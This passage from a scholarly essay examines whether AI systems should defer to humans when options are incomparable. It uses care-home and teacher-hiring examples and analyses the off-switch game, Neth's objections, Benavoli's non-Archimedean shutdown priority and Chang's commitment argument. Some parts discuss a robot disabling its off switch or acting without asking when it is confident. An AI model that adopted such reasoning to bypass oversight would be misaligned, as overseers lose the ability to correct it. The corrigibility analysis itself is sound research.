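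The paper illustrates these results on a five-by-five grid, where an agent earns reward for reaching a target in one corner and for reaching the top row. A simulated expert supplied 5,000 comparisons, and results were averaged over ten runs. The learned rewards closely matched the true ones. Adding a third objective, avoiding obstacles, caused part of the obstacle penalty to leak into the other two objectives, as the theory predicts. No human took part, and the expert's answers were generated from the same model that the system was fitting. The example therefore supports the mathematics but provides no evidence that people use the word "incomparable" the way the model assumes.

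### What people mean when they won't choose

Drago and colleagues acknowledge that a person may also call options incomparable because the question is ambiguous or information is missing. They set those cases aside, but an assistant can't. Earlier work shows how much the interpretation matters. For *Indecision Modeling* (2021), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. Everyone answered the same 15 questions, but one group of 62 could choose to flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to name a patient.

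The first group gave 581 votes to the more popular patients and 74 to the less popular ones, and asked for a coin flip 275 times (30 per cent). The second group gave 751 and 149 votes. If people flip coins only when the patients seem equally deserving, splitting each coin flip into two half-votes should reproduce the second group's results. Splitting the flips gave the more popular patients 77 per cent of the votes, compared with 83 per cent in the second group, and discarding the flips gave them 89 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations at the 1 per cent level, but their test treats the votes as independent even though each participant cast fifteen.

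If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin favoured the popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they had to choose. Their choices weren't random, which counts against exact equality. But this doesn't establish incomparability, since someone with a weak preference might also choose to flip a coin.

McElfresh and colleagues describe three families of explanation, which would call for different responses from a care-home assistant:

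- **Difference.** The daughter sees too small a gap between the homes, so either would do. The authors link this to Chang's idea of parity, which is misleading, because options on a par can be very different.
- **Desirability.** She thinks neither home is good enough, in which case the assistant should look for a third. People may also hesitate because both options are attractive.
- **Conflict.** Neither home is better in every respect. This is the only explanation of the three that resembles the incomparability of A and B.

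In a second study, participants made 40 kidney comparisons each, with the coin flip available. Of the 132 whose answers were kept, 26 never used it. Some principals may therefore never send the signal, even if the assistant gives them a button for it.

Other researchers have looked for hesitation in forced choices. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, surveyed US adults about conflicts between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity in AI behaviour. In one scenario, a user with limited savings has had a bad day at work and wants help writing an immediate resignation letter. The AI can either write it straight away or first take the user through the consequences. The 1,649 people in the final sample saw each of ten such conflicts twice, with the options in opposite orders. On average, they made the same choice both times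 79 per cent of the time.

Mitic and colleagues interpret the other 21 per cent as "indifference rather than noise". Their evidence is that people took about nine seconds longer over the pairs on which they switched, and that the scenarios with the most switching also had the longest response times. This counts against careless clicking, but it doesn't show whether people were slow because the options seemed nearly equal, because the values conflicted, or because they were unsure what would happen to the user.

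The small-improvement test could help distinguish near-indifference from incomparability. If the user had three more months of savings, people who had been nearly indifferent should mostly choose the letter in both orders, while continued switching would make incomparability more plausible. Without this test, the data support only the conclusion that there is no stable preference.

The share of people without a stable preference may also be higher than 21 per cent. Someone who mentally tosses a coin each time will give matching answers half the time. If all the switching came from such people, there would have been no stable preference in about 41 per cent of cases. Mitic and colleagues build each person's value profile only from the pairs on which the answers matched, so they would count some of those coin tosses as values and exclude the answers that visibly showed hesitation.

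### Can language models recognise it?

A language model can read the daughter's messages and describe her choice as difficult. Wang accepts this but denies that it counts as identifying incomparability. He argues that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text, with no stake in the wine or the architecture. Even if we treat its answers as choices, he says, no study has shown that language models can identify options as incommensurable. In his view, the economic studies assume complete preferences, and the studies of moral dilemmas don't distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty.

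Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-source OSS-120B on questions about stated preferences, some of which had no determinate answer.

One task involved comparing bundles of items. Suppose the daughter ranks a night nurse first, then a garden, a private room and a piano. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer a home with only the night nurse or one with the other three. On almost every such question, all four models chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when the other had 20 items, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. When they could write and run code, they got every such comparison wrong because they built the same assumption into the program.

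In a second task, the models received a list of comparisons and had to say whether one item ranked above another. If the daughter prefers B to C and C to D, then she prefers B to D, but a pair with no such chain is unranked. When no chain existed, Claude and Gemini tended to give a definite answer anyway or reject the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B labeled such pairs incomparable, but they stopped searching too soon and gave the same label to many pairs that a longer chain would have ranked. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini, but Claude chose it too often.

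Some language models output "incomparable" when it is correct, but a system that gives this answer whenever its search fails will often be right by accident. The task also concerns what follows from an incomplete list, and the person behind the list might have a complete ranking that she hasn't stated. A correct answer of "incomparable" therefore shows a gap in the information, which may or may not be a gap in her values. Newer models may do better on these tasks, but that alone wouldn't answer Wang.

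Studies of moral choices come closer to value conflict but give models a cruder way to respond. Dickerson and colleagues also let their models choose a coin flip in the kidney dilemmas, and the models rarely did, unlike people. Fine-tuning (further training) on a small set of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though still not in a way that fully matched the human pattern. This shows that training can change how often a model hesitates. But a coin flip can express equality, conflict or reluctance to decide, so the result doesn't show that the model hesitates for the right reason.

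These studies therefore don't refute Wang's claim. He also claims that behaviour alone could never clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, which seems too strong. The small-improvement test is a test of behaviour, and he relies on it to show that his ensemble identifies hard choices. The test can't rule out uncertainty by itself, but researchers who write the test cases can control what information is missing.

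A fair test could give a model four versions of the care-home problem. In the first, the homes have identical scores. In the second, the daughter has a definite weight but an inspection report is missing. In the third, she says any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would be faithful to her values, and the homes are A and B. The fourth keeps that range, but the homes are E and A. A model that recognised incomparability would give four different kinds of answer, and it would keep its third answer after home A hired the night nurse. None of the studies above uses this combination.

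Until a model passes such a test, it seems safer to split the work. A language model can read the inspection reports and talk to the daughter about visits and nursing, then propose scores and a range of weights. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether any home scores highest across the whole range. The engineers should write that check themselves, because the models in the bundle experiment turned their own assumptions into code. The daughter could then look at the range and correct it if, say, she would never give closeness a weight as high as 0.7.

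## Whether asking is worth anything when there is no hidden answer

Once that check flags A and B, the assistant has to decide whether to ask the daughter to choose. The standard reason for a machine to defer is that it is unsure what the human wants and the human knows better. When the options are incomparable, it isn't obvious what she knows that the assistant doesn't.

### The off-switch game

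Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn the standard reason into a simple model. A robot aims to maximise a human's utility and is considering an action that would give her utility U. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off has a utility of zero.

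| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit of a good action and avoids the harm of a bad one. Its gain over the better of its other two moves is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}.

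The first term is how much the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second is how much it gains by waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, waiting is strictly best, even if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good.

The proof assumes that proposing costs nothing and that the human judges U correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the second assumption by letting her make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

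Δ = σ² × (how sharply her approval responds to U) − |μ| × (how often she overrules the robot's best guess).

Waiting for a human's decision is worth more when the robot is less certain and worth less when the human's decisions are more erratic. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has the information to decide what to do and the toddler doesn't.

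Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but eventually reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

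Giving the human more information can make an AI defer less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies how deference depends on what each side can observe, includes games where this happens and others where the AI defers less when it is given less information itself.

### What a question is worth if the daughter has a hidden weight

In the care-home version of the game, the assistant proposes A and books B if the daughter turns it down. U is then A's lead over B, which is 7w − 3. If the assistant considers every w from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, the lead is equally likely to be anything from −0.9 to 1.9.

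Booking A without asking has an expected score of 6.0. There is a 32 per cent chance that B is better for her, and when it is, it is better by 0.45 points on average. Asking lets the assistant switch to B in exactly those cases, which adds 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.14 points, and raises the expected score to about 6.14. The formula for Δ gives the same gain. The daughter doesn't need to know her weight, as long as she can tell which home she prefers.

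So asking is worth up to 0.14 points. For comparison, the extra night nurse at home A is worth 0.25 points at a weight of 0.5. If having no home scores zero, a 2.4 per cent chance of losing both places while the daughter thinks would cancel the benefit of asking.

How much a question is worth depends on what the assistant already knows. If it considered every value of her weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, asking would be worth about 0.64 points. If it already knew that her weight was between 0.45 and 0.65, asking would be worth nothing, because she would choose A at any weight in that range.

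### If her answers are unreliable

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the off-switch result depends on assumptions that real AI systems are unlikely to meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about free information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. For an agent that chooses among actions f after learning some fact E, it says that

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

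where the sum runs over the facts the agent might learn. In other words, choosing after learning is, in expectation, at least as good as choosing now.

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that either condition will hold. Designers might want a system to give extra weight to the worst case, or to use a range of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for an exact one. Such agents sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid free information. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced system would presumably realise that its own updating could go wrong. Neth argues that even a very small probability of such a failure creates some situation in which a rational agent turns down free information.

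His other objection applies even if Good's assumptions hold. He adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises it to 40.5. Now suppose there is a probability ε that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, because Rob misheard her or because she is deceiving herself. The value of asking falls to

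0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

The care-home assistant can tolerate much more error from the daughter because it starts out less confident. If she named the wrong home with probability ε, regardless of how far apart the homes were, asking would be worth 0.14 − 0.79ε, which is positive until ε reaches about 18 per cent. Real mistakes are likely to be most common when the homes are nearly equally good, where they do the least harm, so asking would probably still be worthwhile if she were wrong even more often than that.

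Neth's example also shows the difference between deferring and learning. If Rob defers, he has to follow Alice's answer. If he only listens, he can still choose for himself, and Good's theorem guarantees that listening doesn't lower his expected value. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Likewise, if the care-home assistant thought the daughter's answers were wrong more than 18 per cent of the time, it would book A even if she said "B".

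Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. The game was appealing because designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly, since an uncertain machine would let people correct it. If answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its starting probabilities, which are presumably as hard to get right as the preferences. The consequences could be far worse than an unwanted hotel booking. In another example Neth takes from Russell, a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, permanently turning the sky orange.

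Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the fullest reply in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which answers a list of criticisms that closely match Neth's. To the criticism that updating is intractable, they reply that approximate methods are much better than ignoring uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot learned a human's utility from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, but robots that kept an approximate measure of their uncertainty often did. The choice of approximation made little difference.

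Benavoli and colleagues include human error in their model from the start, and they argue that a human has no incentive to lie to a machine that is trying to help her. But she can mislead it without meaning to. When the human makes errors and the robot is uncertain, they prove only that deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is at least as high as that of the alternatives. They therefore seem to concede Neth's main point, that deference is not guaranteed. They acknowledge that it is still an open problem how a system should keep updating its beliefs over time, and whether it might decide not to update them at all.

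### What a question is worth if she has no single weight

Neth's objection is about answers that may be false. If the daughter's values are consistent with every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 and don't single one out, an answer of "A" or "B" would not be false, but the assistant would learn nothing from it about which home is better for her.

Suppose she would toss a coin if the assistant asked her to choose. Asking then gives a 50 per cent chance of each home, so the expected score of asking is the average of the two homes' scores.

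| Weight on closeness (w) | Book A | Book B | Ask, and she tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.20 | 6.10 | 5.65 |
| 3/7 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.75 |
| 0.7 | 6.80 | 4.90 | 5.85 |

Asking scores almost a point less than booking A at a weight of 0.7, but 0.45 points more at 0.3. Asking is therefore incomparable with booking A, and also with booking B. An assistant that stopped to ask whenever its options were incomparable would then have a reason to ask whether it should ask about the booking.

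Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related point about a human who presses the off switch at random. Waiting then gives a mixture of the action and the switch-off, which can't be better than the better of the two. Similarly, asking doesn't beat both homes in any row of the table, or at any admissible weight. But the better home changes from row to row, so the assistant can't use this result to decide between them.

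That matters as soon as asking carries a penalty. Broome's rule allows only options that come first, or tie for first, on some admissible weighting. Asking meets that condition only at w = 3/7, where it ties with both homes, so any penalty rules it out. It remains maximal, though, until the penalty reaches 0.45 points, when booking A is at least as good on every admissible weighting. But the assistant could toss the coin itself and get the same expected scores without interrupting her.

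Averaging over the weights, as if one of them were correct but unknown, doesn't justify asking either. Asking averages 5.75, a quarter of a point less than A's 6.0.

People rarely decide about a parent's care by tossing a coin, so suppose instead that she answers according to whichever admissible weight comes to mind, with all of them equally likely. She would choose A 68 per cent of the time, and asking would score about 5.5 at a weight of 0.3 and 6.2 at 0.7. Asking would still be incomparable with booking A.

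In this version, an assistant that wrongly assumed a hidden weight would return to its earlier calculation and value the question at 0.14 points. It would get this figure by scoring each home with the weight that prompted her answer, which makes her answer look right. If another weight had come to mind, the opposite answer would have looked just as good. To justify counting the momentary weight, the assistant would have to show that her answer changes which home is better for her, not that it reveals which one is.

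Incomparability alone therefore gives an assistant no informational reason to ask, though the assistant may have such a reason because it is uncertain about something else. Earlier, it saw a 20 per cent chance that her range was 0.3 to 0.4, where B always scores higher. If a few questions would reveal her range, the assistant would switch to B in that case and gain between 0.2 and 0.9 points, depending on which weight in that range is used to score the homes. The questions are therefore worth 20 per cent of that gain, or between 0.04 and 0.18 points. The 30 per cent chance it gave to the homes being incomparable adds nothing to their value.

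She might also know something relevant about her father, such as that he can't stand the manager of home B. That would be a good reason to ask her, but it would be just as good a reason if the assistant's scores had ranked the homes.

### Deferring when preferences are incomplete

Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to people with incomplete preferences. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of her past choices, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility. The robot then compares a new option with the status quo. It can implement the new option, do nothing, or defer to her.

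They first assume that the human has a single utility function but makes random errors, a case for which they had already proved the results in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had modelled an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, which they consider unrealistic. They also cover a human who can't detect small differences in utility and is allowed to say so. If the robot knows her utilities exactly and the difference is too small for her to detect, deferring is always worse than at least one alternative. In the care-home case, an assistant that was certain of a weight of 0.42 would book B, which is ahead by 0.06 points, instead of asking a daughter who couldn't detect the difference.

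Next, they consider a human who has several utility functions but is forced to choose, and suppose that she combines them using a weight that varies around an average. Say the daughter's weight averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She would choose A over B about 76 per cent of the time, but she would almost always choose A+ (home A with the night nurse) over A, since that choice involves no trade-off. She is rational, but to a robot that assumes a single utility function, she seems to make mistakes whenever her values conflict. If the robot were certain that her true weight was 0.5, it would expect 5.88 points from asking her and 6.0 from booking A, so it would stop consulting her.

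Developers commonly train language models by making people choose between pairs of answers. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start" because it forces a choice. Like Drago and colleagues, they would let people say that two options are incomparable and have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. One option then dominates another if it has higher utility under every function. Their model assumes that the human keeps the status quo unless the new option dominates it. The table compares their results on deferring with those for a single utility function.

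| Human | Robot's knowledge of her utilities | One utility function | Several utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain | Ties with the best alternative | Never dominated |
| Makes errors | Certain | Never optimal | Always dominated |
| Rational | Uncertain | Always optimal | Never dominated |
| Makes errors | Uncertain | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

"Never dominated" is much weaker than "optimal", although Benavoli and colleagues describe the two sets of results as "essentially equivalent". Suppose the assistant has already reserved B, is considering a switch to A, and knows that the daughter's range is 0.3 to 0.7. A doesn't beat B at both ends of the range, so by assumption she keeps B. Deferring, switching to A and doing nothing are all undominated, so the theorem is no reason to prefer deferring. The daughter would keep B whether or not the assistant consulted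 her, so if messaging her has any downside at all, doing nothing dominates deferring.

The paper restricts its results to cases where one option is strictly better than the other, and states that otherwise the robot remains undecided and takes no action. This restriction is necessary because "always dominated" fails when the options are incomparable. If the daughter makes errors, deferring to her gives the assistant a mixture of homes A and B, and the coin-toss table shows that neither home dominates that mixture.

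The result for a rational human and an uncertain robot can also fail. Suppose the father has a place in a home that scores 5 on both of the daughter's utility functions. The assistant finds another home that scores 4 on one function and 7 on the other, but it can't tell which score belongs to which function. If it asks, she keeps the current place, because the new home doesn't dominate it either way, and the result is 5 on both functions. If it moves the father without asking, the expected score is 5.5 on both, so asking is dominated.

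The proof treats each utility function separately, as if the daughter could always get the higher score on each. She can do that only if one home is at least as good as the other on both functions. The same failure can occur with normal distributions, which the paper assumes throughout, so the counterexample doesn't depend on there being just two possibilities. If the expected improvement on each function is one standard deviation and the two improvements are independent, asking achieves only about 91 per cent of the improvement expected from moving immediately.

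This results partly from the rule that the human keeps the status quo when she can't rank the options. The rule gives the current home an advantage that doesn't come from her values, and a choice between two vacant places may have no status quo to keep.

Benavoli and colleagues expect robots that learn several utility functions to defer more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one. That is plausible, but the extra deferring would come from the robot's uncertainty and should decrease as the robot learns. A robot that had learned the daughter's range perfectly would still find A and B incomparable, but it would learn nothing more by asking.

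### Reasons that do not depend on information

Benavoli and colleagues want a robot to obey a shutdown instruction however useful its current task is, and here their argument no longer relies on the human knowing more. A fixed bonus for obeying works only if it exceeds anything the robot could gain from its tasks, and with enough tasks the total gain could exceed any finite bonus. They therefore rank options first by whether they comply with the instruction and only then by how well they serve the task. The term "non-Archimedean" in their title refers to this ranking, in which no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The robot complies because the instruction has priority, whether or not it learns anything about the human's preferences.

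An assistant could have a similar reason to ask about incomparable options. If the daughter has told it never to book a home without her approval, her instruction applies even if she would decide by tossing a coin. Even without such an instruction, she may have the authority to decide about her father's care. Chang's theory offers another reason to ask, since the daughter may be able to give herself a new reason to choose a home by committing herself to it.

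## The argument that only a human can commit

If people have that power, the daughter's answer can be worth having even though there was nothing for her to find out. Chang uses the idea to argue that AI systems should stop at hard choices, by which she means choices between options that are on a par. She develops the argument over several works. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some options are on a par.
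2. When options are on a par, their merits alone never make it permissible to toss a coin between them.
3. A rational agent can commit to one of the options, or drift into one without standing behind it.
4. Committing to an option creates a reason for it, and that reason can make it the option she has most reason to choose.
5. A machine cannot commit for her.
6. So a machine that meets options on a par should halt and wait for a human.

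A school is using an AI system to recruit a physics teacher and has two candidates left. Nadia's lessons are thrilling, but she is disorganised. Owen's are duller, but he is dependable and patient with pupils who struggle. The headteacher has watched both of them teach and thinks neither is the better candidate. An extra year's experience would make Nadia slightly stronger, but the headteacher still wouldn't rank her above Owen.

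### Are the candidates on a par?

The head's reaction to the extra year suggests that she doesn't regard the two as equally good. According to *Hard Choices*, two options are on a par if they have very different qualities but are in the same "neighbourhood" of value overall. Nadia and Owen seem to fit that description. But Chang admits that these conditions are imprecise, and a programmer couldn't turn them into a test. A system that compared several weightings would flag the pair, but it would also flag them if "better" were merely vague here, as Broome thinks.

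In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) help to rule out one alternative, formal incomparability. They call two things formally incomparable only if there is no value by which to compare them, as when someone tries to compare the number 54 and the colour green for tastiness. Two applicants can always be compared as candidates for the post, so they are not formally incomparable. Vagueness is harder to rule out, and it matters because in *Human in the Loop!* Chang allows a machine to settle a vague case arbitrarily. Anyone who shares Broome's view can therefore reject the argument's first premise.

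### Tossing a coin

Chang defends the second premise by contrasting parity with other reasons a choice can be hard. She says that choosing under uncertainty is like choosing between two black boxes, so a coin toss is always permissible. That is too strong, since an assistant that thinks home A has a 68 per cent chance of being better should book it. She also allows a toss between options that nobody can compare, because she considers them outside the scope of rational choice. Presumably parity is different because the chooser can compare what the options offer, and a toss ignores that comparison.

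Wang's holiday example counts against the word "never", since he sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang can reply that saving an evening's deliberation is an outside reason to toss a coin, in which case they agree about what he should do. But Chang still has to say that the merits of the two cities count at least somewhat against the toss, which Wang denies. She also thinks choices of toaster and hairstyle can be hard in the same way, so she has to say the same about those, which is difficult to believe about toasters.

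If a coin toss seems wrong only for high-stakes choices, the premise holds only for those choices. A machine might then have to halt in the teacher and care home cases, but not in the holiday case.

### Committing and drifting

In *Hard Choices*, Chang divides reasons by their source. Given reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the fact that Nadia's lessons inspire pupils, while will-based reasons come from the agent herself. When the given reasons are on a par, the head can commit to inspiring teaching, and the same fact then becomes a second, will-based reason to hire Nadia. The head may now have most reason to hire her. Another head with the same two candidates could commit to patience and have most reason to hire Owen, and neither head would have made a mistake.

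The power works only when the given reasons are on a par, so the head can't make an unqualified friend the best candidate by committing to friendship. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else to accept it, and the head can withdraw it a moment later.

Chang argues for this power in three steps. First, committing can't be reduced to believing, desiring or planning, because it involves willing something to be a reason. Second, anyone who does this presupposes that it can succeed, just as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that she can give it that meaning. Third, it would be odd if the act merely triggered a reason that was already there, since the agent takes herself to be creating one. The second step is the weakest, because presupposing that an act can succeed doesn't show that it can. Someone who curses a rival also presupposes that curses work. Stipulation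 succeeds because the meanings of words depend on what speakers decide, but critics would dispute whether reasons can depend on anyone's will.

Laitinen and Sahlgren ask why the power to commit should be limited to parity. People can promise to do things they already had good reason to do, and a meeting can pass a binding resolution when one option is clearly best. Chang can answer the example of promises, because she thinks a promise only triggers a given reason, whereas a commitment itself creates a reason. That still doesn't explain why a commitment should have no effect when one option is slightly ahead.

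Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, cites Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's finding that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, so they can give conflicting answers when asked to choose and when asked to name a price. This supports the idea that a preference may not exist before the choice. But if the daughter favoured home A when choosing and home B when naming a price, the form of the question would have made the difference, and it would be strange to call either answer a commitment. Goodman also cites a study by Silver and colleagues in which infants' choices changed their later preferences much as adults' choices do, though an infant presumably hasn't put her will behind the toy she chose.

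The case for asking may not depend on Chang's theory of reasons. In his paper, Wang takes no position on where reasons come from, but he agrees that people who have no preference can form one by deliberating. If the head comes to care more about inspiring lessons, Nadia suits her better than before.

She doesn't have to commit, though. She might offer Owen the post because his file is on top of the pile, or because her deputy likes him. The head then chooses him intentionally but doesn't stand behind anything about him, which Chang calls drifting. Chang remarks that many law students are drifters, and she considers drifting rational too, because the given reasons permit either candidate.

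It is hard to see how drifting can be rational if tossing a coin is not. A head who takes the top file and a head who tosses a coin both act within their given reasons, and neither stands behind the result. Chang could say that a head who tosses a coin treats the candidates as interchangeable, but the head can do so while knowing how different they are. If the head may take the top file, a recruitment system that always favours the earlier application hasn't chosen any worse on the merits.

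### Acting on a predicted commitment

In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, Chang discussed machines that predict commitments. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang's example was a choice of partner among Tom, Dick and Harry. If someone commits to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, but if she drifts into living with him, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine might predict that she would commit to Harry, but Chang said that unless she actually does, its values will differ from hers.

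The school's recruitment system might correctly predict nine times out of ten which candidate the head would commit to, and offer Nadia the job on that basis. Even a correct prediction creates no new reason to choose Nadia, so she isn't yet the better candidate. The system might also treat inspiring teaching as the head's priority in later appointments, although the head has never made it one.

That is a good reason not to record a prediction as a commitment, but a weaker reason not to act on the prediction. Hiring Nadia is no worse on the merits than hiring Owen, and the head can commit to her afterwards. Chang herself says that someone can commit to a life with George even if he has only been a casual fling until now. Suppose six heads in ten would commit if the system asked them, and four of those six would later commit to whichever teacher it hired without asking. Asking all ten would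 then produce only two commitments that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

The predictions may also be less informative than they seem. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, argues that commitments are internal acts of will and that observing behaviour won't reveal exactly what they are. Her later remark about prediction seems more favourable to machines, but her earlier point is a good reason to be cautious about the data. The head's record of appointments, like Wang's holiday booking, doesn't show whether a choice was a commitment or drift, so a system trained on it would learn to predict both.

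The deputy head can't commit on the head's behalf any more than an AI can, because in Chang's sense people can only commit for themselves. Yet people still let others make hard choices for them. A solicitor with power of attorney may have to choose a client's care home, and we would ask whether she respected the client's values, not whether the client had committed to that home. So the fifth premise is plausible, but it also applies to human representatives whom we are content to let choose.

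### Could a system change its own objectives?

Wang asks whether a machine could resolve a hard choice for itself, a question he calls the resolution problem. He uses "resolve" to mean acquiring a preference through deliberation that changes the chooser's own priorities. Tossing a coin or going back to a single set of weights would select an option without doing this. Wang expects the problem to remain even if engineers build systems that recognise hard choices. Some systems can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but humans design the procedures for these changes to serve human purposes, whereas people, he says, don't usually revise their aims under the authority of a higher being.

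The contrast is less sharp than it looks. If a teacher values patience because her school designed its training to instill it, we would still call the value hers. But even a system that met Wang's standard wouldn't refute Chang's fifth premise. If the recruitment system deliberated and gave more weight to inspiring lessons, it would have changed its own objectives, and the head would have no new reason to hire Nadia.

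Wang considers whether anyone should build a system that can revise its own aims. His main worry is that it could end up pursuing aims that conflict with ours. Resolving hard choices requires only revisions within certain boundaries, but he thinks those boundaries may be difficult to draw. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves, and a system whose objectives change would be harder to interpret.

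However, there may be choices where waiting for a human is impractical and picking arbitrarily is inappropriate. Wang also suggests that randomising breaks the causal link between a system's internal states and its choice. If anyone is to hold AI systems accountable for hard choices, the systems would have to resolve those choices themselves. He calls this a big "if" and reaches no overall verdict.

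The accountability argument seems weak in the school case, because the school would be answerable for using a system that picked teachers at random. The argument from impractical delays is better, but it works only if the choice is urgent and grave and nobody could have settled it in advance.

### Designers, users and committees

If a human has to commit, it matters which human. The developers could program the recruitment system to prefer inspiring teachers, but Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that this would solve the problem. The system would no longer identify the choice between Nadia and Owen as hard, and it would face new hard choices, such as one between Nadia and a slightly improved Owen. The developers may also lack the standing to commit the school, just as people who build a faulty voting machine exercise power over an election without casting anyone's vote.

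The point about standing is the strongest. The other two apply to people as well. Once the head has committed to inspiring lessons, she no longer finds the original choice hard either, which was the purpose of committing. New hard choices will arise, but there should be fewer. In the care-home example, A and B are unranked whenever B's care score is above about 5.7. If the daughter's commitment to closeness rules out weights below 0.5, they are unranked only when B scores above 8.

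Users have the standing that developers lack. But Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that settings chosen in advance can lead to new hard choices too, so a user who wanted to make each choice herself would need to control the machine in real time. They accept that it would work for a delivery robot to stop and phone her, although the robot would then not be fully autonomous. They think other people should perhaps have a say as well when a machine affects them, as a self-driving car does.

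Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterpret Chang's idea for several stakeholders. They are interested in the politics of hard choices, including how the parties deal with one another when each has or wants power over the outcome. Chang's theory doesn't transfer easily to such cases. If the head commits to inspiring lessons and the chair of governors commits to patience, each has most reason to support a different candidate, and neither has given the other a reason to change sides. They can vote, but the result needn't express a shared commitment. The care home raises a similar problem, because the father is the one who will live there. If he can commit to a home, his commitment surely matters more than his daughter's.

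### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman argues that parity sets a firm limit on what AI can decide. Machine learning systems pursue an objective that reduces everything good or bad about an outcome to a single number. Stuart Russell proposed that machines could learn what people value by observing their choices. Goodman replies that someone facing a hard choice has no such numbers for a machine to learn, because part of what she values depends on a commitment she hasn't made yet. He concludes that making machines more intelligent won't enable them to resolve hard choices.

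The limit applies to systems with a single score. Wang's ensemble wouldn't resolve a hard choice either, but it would let a system detect one.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would do the work well. A system that recommends exactly those 80 people gives every good candidate the same chance but recommends more men than women. A system that recommends equal numbers must pass over good men or recommend unsuitable women. Goodman cites a survey listing more than twenty definitions of fairness, and a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions are in general incompatible. He concludes that some definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one, which an AI system can then apply.

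But incompatible definitions aren't necessarily on a par. Each may have some advantage, yet one may be clearly better for a particular job, just as home E is clearly better than home A despite being slightly further away. Disagreement doesn't establish parity either, since each person may have a complete ranking. And if people can commit to a definition and let a machine apply it to thousands of applicants, parity limits who may set the standard more than who may make the decisions.

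Goodman also warns that drifting can be terrible when the ethical stakes are high. He mentions the main character of Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder, and Hannah Arendt's remarks about people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. In both examples one option was plainly worse, so neither shows drifting between options on a par. Goodman says that delegating some hard choices to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". But a machine that can't commit can still select a teacher, so he needs a separate argument that letting it do so is wrong.

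### From "cannot commit" to "should halt"

Wang quotes Chang as concluding that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". This doesn't quite follow from Chang's premises, because if drifting is rational, the head could rationally let the system choose. The argument also needs the claim that people should have the chance to commit before a machine acts.

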